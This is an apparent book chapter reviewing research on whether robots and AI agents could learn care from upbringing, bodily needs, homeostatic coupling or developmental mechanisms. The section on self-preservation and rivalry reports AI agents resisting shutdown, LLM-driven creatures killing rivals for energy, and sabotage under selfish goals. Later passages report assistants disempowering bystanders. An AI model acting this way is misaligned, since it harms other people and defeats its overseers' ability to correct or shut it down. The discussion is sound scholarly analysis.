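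Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose that people share an evolved fear system, centred on a brain region called the amygdala, which reacts automatically to such dangers and is largely outside conscious control. The evidence from humans is less consistent than the evidence from monkeys. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* reports that support for prepared fears varies across human experiments, and *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions?* describes the results for spiders as mixed and those for snakes as stronger. In a 2008 experiment by Dubi and colleagues, toddlers learned to avoid a rubber snake or spider from their mothers' reactions, but they learned to avoid a rubber flower or mushroom equally well.

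A robot with an unbiased learning method would presumably learn from the flower film as easily as from the snake film. It would then fear whatever its human family showed fear of, and its fears might be more sensible than human ones. Cook and Mineka note that people rarely develop phobias of electrical outlets or guns, although these may be at least as likely to hurt them. A robot that feared outlets more than snakes would probably last longer, but its fears would be less human-like.

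### How people come to treat someone as a sibling

Prepared fears concern danger to oneself. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) studied why people make sacrifices for their siblings and feel disgust at the thought of sex with them, reactions that are closer to morality. Natural selection favours both, because siblings share many genes and the children of close relatives are more often unhealthy. Since people cannot see genes, Lieberman and colleagues proposed that the brain estimates relatedness from two kinds of experience: seeing one's own mother care for the other child as a newborn, and the number of years the two children live together while growing up.

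They tested this on more than 600 people. Some participants counted the favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and rated their willingness to donate a kidney. Others rated or ranked their disgust at imagined sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 wrongful acts that included sex and marriage between siblings. The researchers compared these answers with family history. They measured exposure to newborn care indirectly, by assuming that participants had seen their mother care for a newborn sibling if they had lived with that sibling from birth and were certain they had the same mother. Younger siblings could not have seen an older sibling cared for as a newborn.

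The table gives the correlation between years of living together and each response. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Response | Had not seen newborn care | Had seen newborn care |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Sexual disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Sexual disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

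Among people who had not seen a mother caring for the newborn, years of living together predicted every response. The correlation with altruism was 0.41, which accounts for only about 17% of the variation. Among those who had seen it, years together made almost no difference to altruism. They were more altruistic on average, scoring 8.5 on a scale that runs to 16, compared with 7.0 for the others. Lieberman and colleagues estimated that it took 14 to 18 years of living together to have the same effect as seeing a mother with the newborn.

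Conscious belief about relatedness seemed to matter less. Years of living together predicted altruism and sexual aversion even towards siblings whom participants believed to be adopted or stepsiblings. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* likewise found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did.

Living with his sister for years during childhood makes a brother more willing to give her a kidney and less willing to sleep with her. Advocates of embodiment could fairly claim this as a case of shared bodily life creating a value, since the children have to be physically present. But nothing about sharing a house determines that it should raise one motive and lower the other. A household robot with a perfect record of births and shared meals could identify relatives more accurately than the children do, without becoming more generous to anyone.

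Lieberman and colleagues also argue that a child couldn't learn which cues indicate relatedness. To discover that people it has lived with for years tend to share its genes, the child would need to check its guesses against their true relatedness, which is what it is trying to find out. This argument shows that a child can't learn to estimate relatedness by trial and error, but it doesn't rule out the cruder possibility that familiarity by itself makes people fonder of each other and less sexually attracted, without any estimate of relatedness.

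That possibility does not easily explain why the number of years together has no effect among people who saw the newborn care. Parents might be responsible, since they often tell an older child to look after the new baby, which could start a habit of helping, but it is less obvious how such instructions would produce sexual disgust. Lieberman and colleagues could not experiment on families, so they accept that the real cues might be others that closely track the two they measured.

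Another of their checks is less secure. In a group of only 30 people, they found that years with an opposite-sex sibling, but not a same-sex one, predicted moral opposition to incest. This counted against the idea that stable or traditional families simply produce stricter children. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports, also from limited data, that years with a same-sex sibling, but not an opposite-sex one, predicted disgust and moral judgment. The aversion is also only a tendency, and *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* reviews theories of why it sometimes fails, many of which concern these same cues of relatedness.

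### The detached lever

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on Read the Sequences applies the same reasoning to raising an AI. Its title comes from a science-fiction plot in which a captain removes the lever that lets an enemy ship pass through asteroids and takes it home, where it still works. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks people who want to give an AI a loving childhood make the captain's mistake, because they notice upbringing, which varies between families, and overlook the inherited machinery that every child has.

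The essay compares an animal that always has a thick coat with one that grows a thick coat only in the cold. The second animal needs more genetic machinery, because it has to sense cold and grow fur in response. Yet someone who watched the coat appear might attribute it entirely to the weather. Yudkowsky argues that, similarly, a machine that became kind only if its parents were kind would need more design than one that was kind regardless, so people who can't build the simpler machine shouldn't expect to get the more complicated one by accident.

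Children who grow up hearing a mixture of languages without a consistent grammar develop a creole, a language with a full grammar of its own, so they don't simply copy what surrounds them. In Yudkowsky's example, Soviet schools and posters failed to produce selfless workers because people have no inherited response that turns such lessons into selflessness. People do seem to have tendencies to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred.

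A commenter on the essay pointed out a weakness in the comparison with fur. A general learner can have more responses with less design, just as a program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies any two except 6 and 13. A machine that learns well might therefore pick up many responses to its upbringing that nobody designed individually. But this doesn't determine which responses it would pick up, and it could respond to kind parents by learning to exploit them instead of learning to be kind.

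In reply, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that treating an AI program like a human child would not be enough, but asked whether Yudkowsky would at least accept that a grown AI would depend on the environment it was raised in. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that its programmers would determine how it depended on that environment.

The proviso is correct, but Yudkowsky was picturing programmers who wrote an AI's responses "line by line". Engineers who train a neural network choose its structure, experience and reward function, and find out afterwards how the experience has affected it. Brown and Young's maze agents kept a preference for features of their first target, though nobody had programmed that preference. Upbringing can therefore shape a machine's values in ways its makers never planned, which makes Hanson's point stronger than it was in 2008. The maze result gives little reason to hope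 that a kind upbringing will produce a kind machine, because the agents' preferences came from what earned them reward.

### Simple rewards or social drives

Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and other AI alignment researchers developed shard theory, which gives upbringing a much larger role than Cosmides and Tooby do. They think most of the human brain starts out without specific knowledge, and that genes supply only fairly simple rewards, such as a good feeling when sugar touches the tongue. When a baby drinks juice and gets this feeling, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to it. Repeated rewards build a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active in situations like those where it formed. The child comes to want juice itself, and later makes plans to get it. On this account, a person's values are a collection of shards, including those formed around family and friends.

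Turner thinks genes can't specify such values directly, mainly because they have no access to what a person will learn. A brain forms its concept of "my sister" among billions of connections, in a place that differs from person to person, so genes can't simply attach a good feeling to it. They can attach one to a sweet taste, because the wiring from the tongue is much the same in everyone.

The simplest version of this theory, with only a list of rewards and punishments, would not explain why rats learn to associate illness with tastes and not lights, or why monkeys learn to fear crocodiles and not rabbits. A shard theorist can answer that these biases are still crude, since they involve broad classes of sensation and perhaps a few simple shapes. The kin detection findings are harder to reconcile with the theory, because they suggest that an inherited mechanism uses information about particular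 people. But they are also the weakest evidence of the three, since they are correlational.

Byrnes agrees with Turner and Pope that most of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. They differ in how much they expect to find in the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places the innate drives. He thinks these must include social drives, such as one that makes another person's suffering unpleasant to think about. That raises Turner's problem of access, since the brainstem has no concept of another person. Byrnes suggests that innate circuits detect simple signs that someone is present, such as faces and voices, and also the faint version of a feeling that arises when we think about another person having it. Together, these signals could be enough to trigger a response in the brainstem. He presents this as a sketch, and neuroscientists have not yet established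 that the circuits work this way.

Suppose a family raises a robot for ten years. The robot gets reward only for keeping its battery full and its joints undamaged, and it relies on the family's daughter to plug it in. Cosmides and Tooby's view implies that it would learn a great deal about the family but acquire none of the special patterns of human attachment, such as extra generosity towards a baby it had seen as a newborn. Yudkowsky would expect it to use what it learned about the family to protect its battery. According to shard theory, it might come to value the daughter herself, as the child came to value juice, because she was there whenever the reward came. Byrnes would expect it to treat her as a means of getting charged, unless its designers had also given it something like the drive behind compassion.

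These predictions would differ if the family then installed a charger that the robot could use alone. If the robot still helped the daughter when she was in trouble, even when this used up some of its battery charge, that would favour shard theory. If it lost interest in her, that would favour Byrnes and Yudkowsky. Researchers would need to wait a while before deciding, because a habit can outlast the reward that created it and then fade.

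Even a lasting attachment would be narrower than a child's. The robot would have learned to value the person who kept it running, and the same training could have taught it to value the socket that charged it. People who raise wolves by hand, or foster rats with a different strain, can similarly ask what experience can teach animals born with their own drives. If shard theory is right, a robot's designers might not need to build in the social drives that Byrnes wants, as long as they arranged its early experience carefully enough.

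## Simulated agents with bodily needs

Byrnes and the shard theorists disagree about whether a robot rewarded only for looking after its own body could come to care about anyone else. Simulations can test this on a small scale. A researcher can build creatures that run out of energy, let them feed one another, and change one part of their reward at a time. Some of these experiments grew out of proposals by neuroscientists who think a machine should be vulnerable to harm.

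### Proposals for vulnerable machines

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent machine should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation". They would base this goal on homeostasis, the process of keeping internal states within the range a body needs to function. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) notes that a Roomba vacuum cleaner already does this in a simple way when it returns to its charger. Man and Damasio envision a more delicate machine, with a soft skin full of sensors that could detect a cut. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect it to invent its own ways of staying intact and its basic values to be "organically discovered".

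Man and Damasio would give the machine empathy as well as self-preservation, and they don't claim that self-preservation alone would make it kind. They describe empathy as "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, also call for both in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They criticise work on artificial empathy for concentrating on its cognitive side (knowing what others feel) and neglecting its affective side (being moved by it). They think this neglect promotes sociopathic behaviour.

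In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that the second ingredient can develop from the first, because mortal agents that depend on one another can come to care for one another.

### From mortality to care

In their terms, an agent is sensitive to its surroundings if they can change its sensors, its limbs or the policy it acts on. Many simulated robots have little of this sensitivity, since a fall ends the attempt but never bends a leg. An agent is mortal if it can enter a state from which it will never recover and nobody will reset it. Its empowerment is its control over its future options, which researchers measure as

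$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

where $A$ is the agent's sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state it ends up in, and $I$ is how much information the actions carry about that state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. An agent that can reliably reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If somebody locks it in one room and only its location counts, it has 0 bits. A dead agent also has 0 bits, because nothing it does makes any difference.

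The argument is that a mortal agent will eventually die unless it acts to maintain itself, so it needs a drive to do so. It can't prepare separately for every danger in an unpredictable world, so over the long run it should keep many options open. Other agents affect those options, for example by blocking its path or repairing its leg. When agents depend on each other enough, cooperation leaves all of them with more options than rivalry would, so each has a reason to keep the others functioning.

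This reason is still only instrumental, like the reason the robots sharing a charger had to be honest while their lies were likely to be discovered. Christov-Moore and colleagues try to go beyond instrumental reasons by arguing that a vulnerable agent has no sharp boundary between itself and the world, because it controls even its own body imperfectly. It may come to treat anything reliable and coordinated with its own future, including a partner, as part of itself. They call this a "slippery slope" from coordination to care for others.

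An agent that counts reliable things as part of itself might not come to care for others. A dependable charger would qualify at least as easily as a moody child, and a prisoner could qualify by being very predictable. Reliability is also a poor guide to who needs help, since a partner who has just been injured is suddenly less reliable. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments of its own, but it suggests how to build them, for instance by making an agent's vision worse as its energy falls. It cites a result from Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man as the most directly relevant to care.

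### Reward as the relief of a need

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2011. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous space and time. The paper describes the method as a link between reinforcement learning and drive reduction, an older psychological theory that animals act to relieve their needs.

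The drive, $D$, is a number for how far an internal state is from where it should be. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next,

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. Taking $\beta$ as 1, a meal that lowers a hungry agent's drive from 4 to 1 earns 3, whereas an agent that starts at 1 can earn at most 1 by eating. The agent can't profit by starving itself to enjoy the meal more. If it lets its drive rise from 1 to 4 it loses 3, and the later meal pays back slightly less than 3 because later rewards count for less.

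Designers can't freely choose the charge at which the drive is lowest, because a real battery fails below a certain charge. But they still have to make the agent register a falling charge as a loss, which inherited reactions do in an animal.

### The food-sharing task

Yoshida and Man based their simplest task on experiments in which a capuchin monkey that could reach food sometimes shared it through a mesh with another that couldn't. In the simulation, an agent called the Possessor has the food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to the Partner, who can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

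The researchers trained Possessors under four conditions, 20 times each. All had the same kind of body and the same learning method, and differed in whether they could observe the Partner's energy and whether the Partner's drive counted towards their own. Where it did, the Possessor's total drive was

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

This is homeostatic coupling, a design in which another agent's unmet need counts as part of one's own drive.

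| Condition | Observes Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, without knowing when the Partner needed it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food especially when the Partner was hungry |

A single step shows why. Yoshida and Man set the drive at $D = -\ln P^*$, where $P^*$ is the desirability of a state: 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. The drive is therefore about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one. Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, it stays fed, with a drive of 0.05. If it passes the food, it has one chance in ten of becoming hungry, so its expected drive is

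$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 3.00 \approx 0.35$$

An uncoupled Possessor does better to eat the food. With coupling, the Possessor's total also includes half of the Partner's hunger. The total is $0.05 + 0.5 \times 3.00 = 1.55$ if the Possessor eats and $0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.05$, or about 0.37, if it passes the food. The lower total is better, so the coupled Possessor should pass.

Without coupling, observing the Partner changes none of the numbers, which is why the cognitive condition made no difference. In this single step, any coupling weight above 0.1 makes passing the better choice, because the Possessor takes on a one-in-ten risk of hunger to end the Partner's certain hunger. But when both agents are hungry and the weight is 0.5, the Possessor feeds itself first, because eating leaves a lower total (1.55) than passing (3.02).

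### Moving bodies and readable expressions

In the second task, the Possessor lives on a line of five positions with food at one end and the Partner trapped at the other. To help, the Possessor must fetch food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous quantity that should stay at 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. The third task puts two agents in an open field where both can move, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move, and rare accidents can disable either agent, so each may need the other to rescue it. In both tasks, agents learned to help only when the researchers coupled the two agents.

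The agents are fully vulnerable only in the open field, because damage there makes it harder for an agent to look after itself. In the first task, a hungry Possessor can eat as easily as a fed one.

Up to this point, the simulator had given the Possessor the Partner's energy level directly. Real animals have to infer how much energy another animal has, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that its body produced from its energy level. The rule that turned energy into expression was random but the same for both bodies. The Possessor trained a small network, the self-decoder, to work out its own energy from its own expression. It then applied the network to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy.

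In the second task, coupled Possessors with a trained self-decoder kept both agents alive for an average of 2,147 steps when they used the Partner's decoded state only in their drive. The average was 2,625 steps when they also used the Partner's expression to choose their actions, and 2,812 when they used its decoded state for this instead. Uncoupled Possessors with a trained self-decoder averaged about 350 steps. A Partner that starts at 0 and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors seem to have given it hardly any food.

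Coupled Possessors also helped their Partners when they could not read their needs accurately. When Yoshida and Man left the self-decoder untrained, it turned the Partner's expression into a garbled estimate, but coupled Possessors still kept the pair alive for between 1,125 and 1,628 steps on average. The researchers did not expect this and cannot fully explain it. In this task, an agent with a stake in its partner's need was a much better companion, even when it read that need badly, than an agent that read it well but had no stake in it.

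The self-decoder worked because both bodies expressed the same state in the same way. A robot that learned what its own low battery looked like from outside would learn nothing about how a tired human face looks. It could learn to read faces from many labelled photographs, but then the skill would not come from its own body. Studies of people born unable to feel pain can address whether people need to have felt something to recognise it in others.

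### Where the concern came from

The researchers supplied the coupling. Putting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives

$$r = \beta \times (\text{fall in own drive}) + 0.5\,\beta \times (\text{fall in partner's drive})$$

so the Possessor earns reward whenever the Partner's hunger is relieved. The agents did have to discover how to help, which in the second task took a whole sequence of actions, but they did not have to discover a reason to. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) themselves describe the coupling as a term in the agent's reward function. They conclude that helping seems to require some motivation beyond each individual's own homeostasis.

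Christov-Moore and colleagues called for this kind of addition in 2023, and the experiment supports them. The 2025 framework cites the experiment as evidence that extending the boundaries of the self helps care to emerge, but the experiment supports that claim less strongly, because no agent in it extended its own boundaries.

Sanyal (2026) argues in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* that coupling is different from a social reward, which adds a bonus for the partner's welfare to the agent's objective. In Sanyal's account, coupling lets the partner's state disturb the agent's own regulation before any planning takes place. Sanyal rebuilt the comparison with a hand-written controller that plans ahead but does not learn. Without coupling, the agent with the food ended with an energy of 0.79 and its partner with 0.19. With coupling, it gave the food away, and they ended with 0.54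 and 0.44. Cutting the coupling, or feeding it a false signal about the partner, stopped the helping without changing the planner.

Coupling an agent's distress to its partner's is a different engineering choice from adding a bonus for the partner's welfare, but that difference doesn't settle where the concern comes from. One of the quantities Sanyal's planner is designed to keep low is "coupled distress", defined as the agent's own distress plus a multiple of its partner's. Removing the coupling ended the helping, but deleting a welfare bonus would have done the same. Sanyal notes that without coupling, information about the partner cannot affect this controller's choices. Observing a partner might have more effect in richer agents.

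Neither experiment includes an agent without needs of its own. Suppose a Possessor could never go hungry and was rewarded only when the Partner's drive fell. If the Partner were hungry, its drive would be 3.00 after the Possessor ate the food and 0.05 after the Possessor passed it, so the Possessor would pass the food every time. In these tasks, then, the agent's own hunger doesn't produce the helping and, if anything, competes with it. Some robots help without hunger or coupling, because a person's unfinished action conflicts with what they predict. In Yoshida and Man's work, the only thing a similar body clearly added was training data for the self-decoder, which contributes to what the agent knows.

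The tasks are also tiny. The network in the food-sharing task has 16 hidden units, and its agent chooses between two actions. Yoshida and Man evaluated their agents in the same kind of environment they had trained them in, so the agents might not help in other situations, whereas a value would carry over. A Possessor in the affective condition could have learned to keep its Partner fed or just to pass food often, just as the simulated mouse could have learned to seek either the cheese or the corner.

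### Interdependence without coupling

In the open-field task, uncoupled agents let each other starve, even though either might need rescuing and the death of one ended the run for both. This seems to be direct evidence against the claim that care can grow from interdependence, but two details of the design weaken it.

The first is that death reduced an uncoupled agent's reward very little. The reward is only the change in drive, so an agent whose energy is already at its target level has nothing left to gain. In the food-sharing task, an uncoupled Possessor that reaches this level and keeps eating earns exactly 0 at every later step, and it also earns 0 if the Partner starves and the run stops. These agents regulate their energy, but the formula does not reward them for staying alive.

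The agents also gave little weight to the distant future. Each step of delay multiplied a reward's weight by 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% as much as an immediate one. An agent in the open field had a 0.0005 chance of an accident at each step, so with this discounting its next accident mattered only about a twentieth as much as an accident now. Saving a partner who might one day return the favour was therefore hardly worth a detour. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect care only in agents that plan over long horizons, so a fair test would need agents that give more weight to future rewards and lose something by dying.

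*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) tested a different part of the framework. Daniel Polani also co-authored the framework. The study simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips, each of which chose its movements to maximise its own empowerment. When the two were about equally strong, they could both swing upright and stay there. When one was much stronger, it tended to hold itself upright and use the tendon to pin the other down. The stronger pendulum generally had more empowerment when it dominated than equals had when they cooperated, so maximising empowerment gave it no reason to cooperate.

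The weaker pendulum did much better when the researchers changed the other's objective to maximising the weaker one's empowerment. As with the coupled Possessors, the designers had redirected an agent's concern towards its partner. The pendulums cannot die and look only 1.3 seconds ahead, so they don't refute an argument about long-lived mortal agents. But an advanced robot might well be the stronger partner in its dealings with people, and in the experiment the stronger pendulum dominated the weaker one when it pursued its own options.

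Other apparent examples of spontaneous care have the same origin. The 2025 framework cites a simulation in which an agent gives up some of its own freedom of action to let a pet out of an enclosure, supposedly without any objective concerning others. The simulation comes from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), in which the agent seeks variety in its actions and in the state of the world, including the pet's location. The agent kept the fence open almost all the time when both kinds of variety counted equally. When only variety of actions counted, the fence was open about half the time and the pet mostly stayed where it began.

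*Emergent Cooperative Thermoregulation in Lunar Swarm Robotics* (2026) describes 20 simulated robots that learn to survive a lunar night by huddling. The robots keep circulating, and whichever has the least stored energy among its neighbours moves into the warm centre. Nobody programmed this considerate-looking rotation, but the designers had already made the welfare of the worst-off the goal by using the final temperature of the coldest robots as the reward.

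The best evidence for interdependence comes from simulated evolution. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), programs that copy themselves arise from random bytes and can steal energy from one another. Every theft destroys some of the energy, which leaves less for all the programs to compute with later. Cooperation evolved even when the programs mixed freely and energy was evenly spread. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), language models played agents of several moral types, and the selfish ones did worst in every setting.

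In both cases, selection played the role that the coupling term played for Yoshida and Man. It removed the lineages or types that cooperated badly, just as it favoured parents who responded to crying. This supports the view that shared dangers can produce cooperative dispositions over generations. It doesn't show that a single agent would acquire such a disposition by learning to stay alive, or that programs that steal less care about their neighbours.

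### Self-preservation and rivalry

Giving a machine bodily needs may also make it dangerous. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal while off. That reason disappears once the job is finished or if someone else can do it better. An agent that values survival for its own sake would still have a reason to resist being switched off. It would also compete with others for electricity, spare parts and anything else they all need.

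Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in charge of simulated creatures that lose energy and die when it runs out. The instructions did not include survival as a goal. When food was plentiful, some creatures shared it. The researchers then placed two creatures side by side with little energy and no food. Each could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in half, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared in 83%.

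The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per model, and the models are old. Calling the situation a game reduced GPT-4o's attacks to 17%. Even so, agents with the same needs and the same shortage behaved differently because of their training, and some killed while others gave their energy away. In another test, GPT-4o always fetched a treasure when the path was safe, but did so only a third of the time when it had to cross lethal poison. Three of the other models crossed the poison every time.

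*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) tested the same five small language models under two different goals. The models used energy for every word they generated and gained it by answering questions. A model that ran out shut down until another donated energy to it. When each model was instructed to maximise its own energy, none donated. When they were instructed to maximise the group's total, one model spent 29% of its actions on donations, nearly all donations went to the two models that ran out fastest, and some donors gave away energy until they shut down. The models needed energy to keep running under both goals, so that need alone produced neither the selfishness nor the sacrifice. Outright hostility was rare. The models could sabotage others' work using little energy, but only one did, and only under the selfish goal.

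According to Science News, Man and Damasio suggest that a robot with feelings would not threaten people provided it could also know what others feel, and they propose two rules, "feel good" and "feel empathy". The experiments on coupling show that knowing what others feel is not enough, so their proposal depends entirely on the obligatory link between the robot's feelings and those of others. It therefore implies that bodily needs alone would not make a machine safe.

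Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share our priorities. They also expect a mortal agent to learn to be cautious about anything irreversible and so avoid drastic gambles.

Caution of this kind protects the agent's own options, so it would give the agent a strong reason to prevent its own permanent shutdown, the most irreversible thing that can happen to it. A human death is equally irreversible, but it matters to the agent only if it reduces what the agent can do later. The comparison with an agent that has no stake in the world is more persuasive, since such an agent could do great harm in pursuit of some other goal. But an agent can have a stake in a working power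 grid without having one in the people who use it.

Coupling could supply that second stake, though it covers only the people the designers include. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to maximise one user's empowerment while a bystander shared the space. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments. For example, an assistant might move a box out of its user's way and block the bystander. A household robot coupled to its owners could disempower their neighbours in the same way.

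Designers could also make the coupling stronger. In the food-sharing task, a weight above 1 makes a hungry Possessor feed a hungry Partner before itself, which would partly answer the worry about rivalry. But Sanyal found that the helper's own losses rose sharply at the strongest coupling tested, and that no tested weight saved the partner when the demands of staying alive were high enough. Stronger coupling also makes the machine's behaviour depend less on having needs of its own.

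## Developmental robots that learn to help

The coupled agents helped because their designers had counted a partner's hunger as part of each agent's own. Babies begin helping strangers soon after their first birthday, without any reward, and some roboticists think a machine could begin helping the same way, even if its designers include no term for anyone else's welfare. They work in developmental robotics, building robots that acquire abilities in stages through experience, as infants do. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, researchers use these robots to test hypotheses about development, and also hope that constraints like a child's will help robots learn. Experiments with robots can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that infants use it.

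### From pain to morality

Minoru Asada, an engineer at Osaka University, has proposed that robots could become moral by way of pain. Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, sets out the hypothesis in five steps:

1. Engineers build a nervous system for pain into a robot.
2. The robot develops something like mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same, and so comes to feel pain in others.
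3. Emotional contagion, empathy and compassion develop from this.
4. A "proto-morality" emerges.
5. The robot becomes a moral agent, and people may owe it moral treatment in return.

Human pain has a sensory part, which registers where the injury is and how strong the pain is, and an affective part, which makes the pain unpleasant and motivates the person to stop it. Asada's team has begun to reproduce the sensory part with a soft touch sensor. A disc containing iron particles sits in silicone rubber above four flat coils, and pressing the rubber moves the disc, which changes the signal in the coils. A hammer blow produces a sharper wave than a rub, so the signal distinguishes the two.

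Asada cites a brain-imaging study by Tania Singer and colleagues in which watching a loved one in pain activated the affective parts of the pain network but not the sensory parts. If that is right, the sensor supplies the sensory part of pain, which matters less for empathy than the affective part. Asada lists connecting the two among the tasks still to be done.

The team has also connected touch sensors to Affetto, a robot that looks like a child's head. Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* reports that Affetto can turn touch and pain signals into facial expressions. Antonio Damasio objected that this is like a robot that smiles when someone talks to it. He thinks Affetto has a way of communicating with people, which is different from computing an internal experience.

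A pain signal could give a robot a value, even if the robot had no internal experience, by changing what it sought and avoided. Affetto's pain signal only changes the robot's expression. Sami Haddadin and a colleague built an artificial nervous system that comes closer to giving a robot a value, because it makes the robot avoid contact that might damage it. They wanted robots to be safe around people and did not study empathy.

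Researchers have modeled the second and third steps separately. In one model by Yukie Nagai and colleagues, a robot's vision is at first too poor to distinguish its own movements from other people's, so it links both to the same motor commands. The links remain when its vision improves, and seeing someone else move then activates the robot's own motor system. Another model starts with only pleasure and displeasure and develops happiness, surprise and anger through interaction with a caregiver, but its designers supplied the initial distinction between good and bad.

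Asada says the moral behaviour at the end of the sequence is "now a story of fantasy". A robot would still have to recall its own pain when it saw someone else in pain, and then act to reduce that pain. Yue (2022) objects in *The Making of Imago Hominis* that Asada gives no empirical evidence even for the first two steps of the sequence.

There is also a gap in the motive. Suppose that a robot did find the sight of an injured person unpleasant. It could get relief by helping, or by turning its head away, which is usually easier. Asada's robot is supposed to learn to relieve the other's pain, but something has to make helping the better of the two options. (Whether people need to have felt pain themselves to care about it in others is a question that patients born without it can help to answer.)

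### A system that finishes what others start

Asada has also worked on a theory of helping that doesn't require pain or empathy. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2014), in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior*, propose that infants help because an unfinished action conflicts with what they predicted. When someone reaches for a ball and can't get it, the infant predicts a grasp that doesn't happen, and completes the action to remove the mismatch.

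Their system first watches people carry out actions such as taking a ball from a table and putting it in a box. It stores each step in a tree, with a count of how often it has seen that step and what came next. During testing it watches someone begin an action and get stuck, perhaps because an object is out of reach or a door is in the way. It picks the most likely next step and calculates a prediction error,

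$$PE = P\,(1 - e^{-n})\,(1 - e^{-(t-T)})$$

where $P$ is the probability of the predicted step, $n$ is how many times the system has seen that step, $t$ is the time since the person's last step began, and $T$ is how long that step usually takes. The error stays at 0 until $t$ exceeds $T$. If it passes 0.6, the system performs the predicted step itself.

If the next step has always been the same, $P = 1$. When the system has seen that step once, the error passes 0.6 about 3 seconds after the person should have moved on. When it has seen the step four times, this takes just under a second. But if two next steps are equally common, $P$ is 0.5 and the system waits forever.

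| Training | Acted | Helped | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions, once each | 9.52% | 0% | 10.4 s |
| 6 actions, twice each | 33.33% | 7.14% | 9.7 s |
| 8 actions, twice each | 45.24% | 11.90% | 6.8 s |
| 12 actions, three times each | 49.99% | 16.66% | 4.3 s |
| 14 actions, four times each | 54.76% | 19.04% | 3.6 s |

The text describes the "helped" figures as shares of the times the system acted, but they fit better as shares of all the failed actions it saw. With the most training, the figures for acting and helping, 54.76% and 19.04%, match 23 and 8 cases out of 42, whereas 19.04% of 23 is not a whole number. On this reading, the system helped in about 35% of the cases where it acted (8 of 23).

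Baraglia and colleagues attribute 80% of the failures at this level of training to the system choosing an unhelpful action and 20% to a wrong prediction. For example, the system could correctly predict that a person was about to grasp the ball and then grasp it itself, which removed its prediction error but left the person without the ball.

The system in the experiment had no body. It received symbols for "reach", "ball" and "closed box", and learned by watching rather than by handling objects. Its only objective was to have its predictions fulfilled.

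### The burglar and the patient

A household robot that works this way could help a burglar. It might have often seen the family reach for a window and then open it. If a burglar reaches for the same window and it sticks, the robot predicts "open", the prediction error rises past 0.6, and the robot opens the window. The formula has no term for who is at the window or what will happen afterwards, and more experience of the family would only make the robot open the window sooner.

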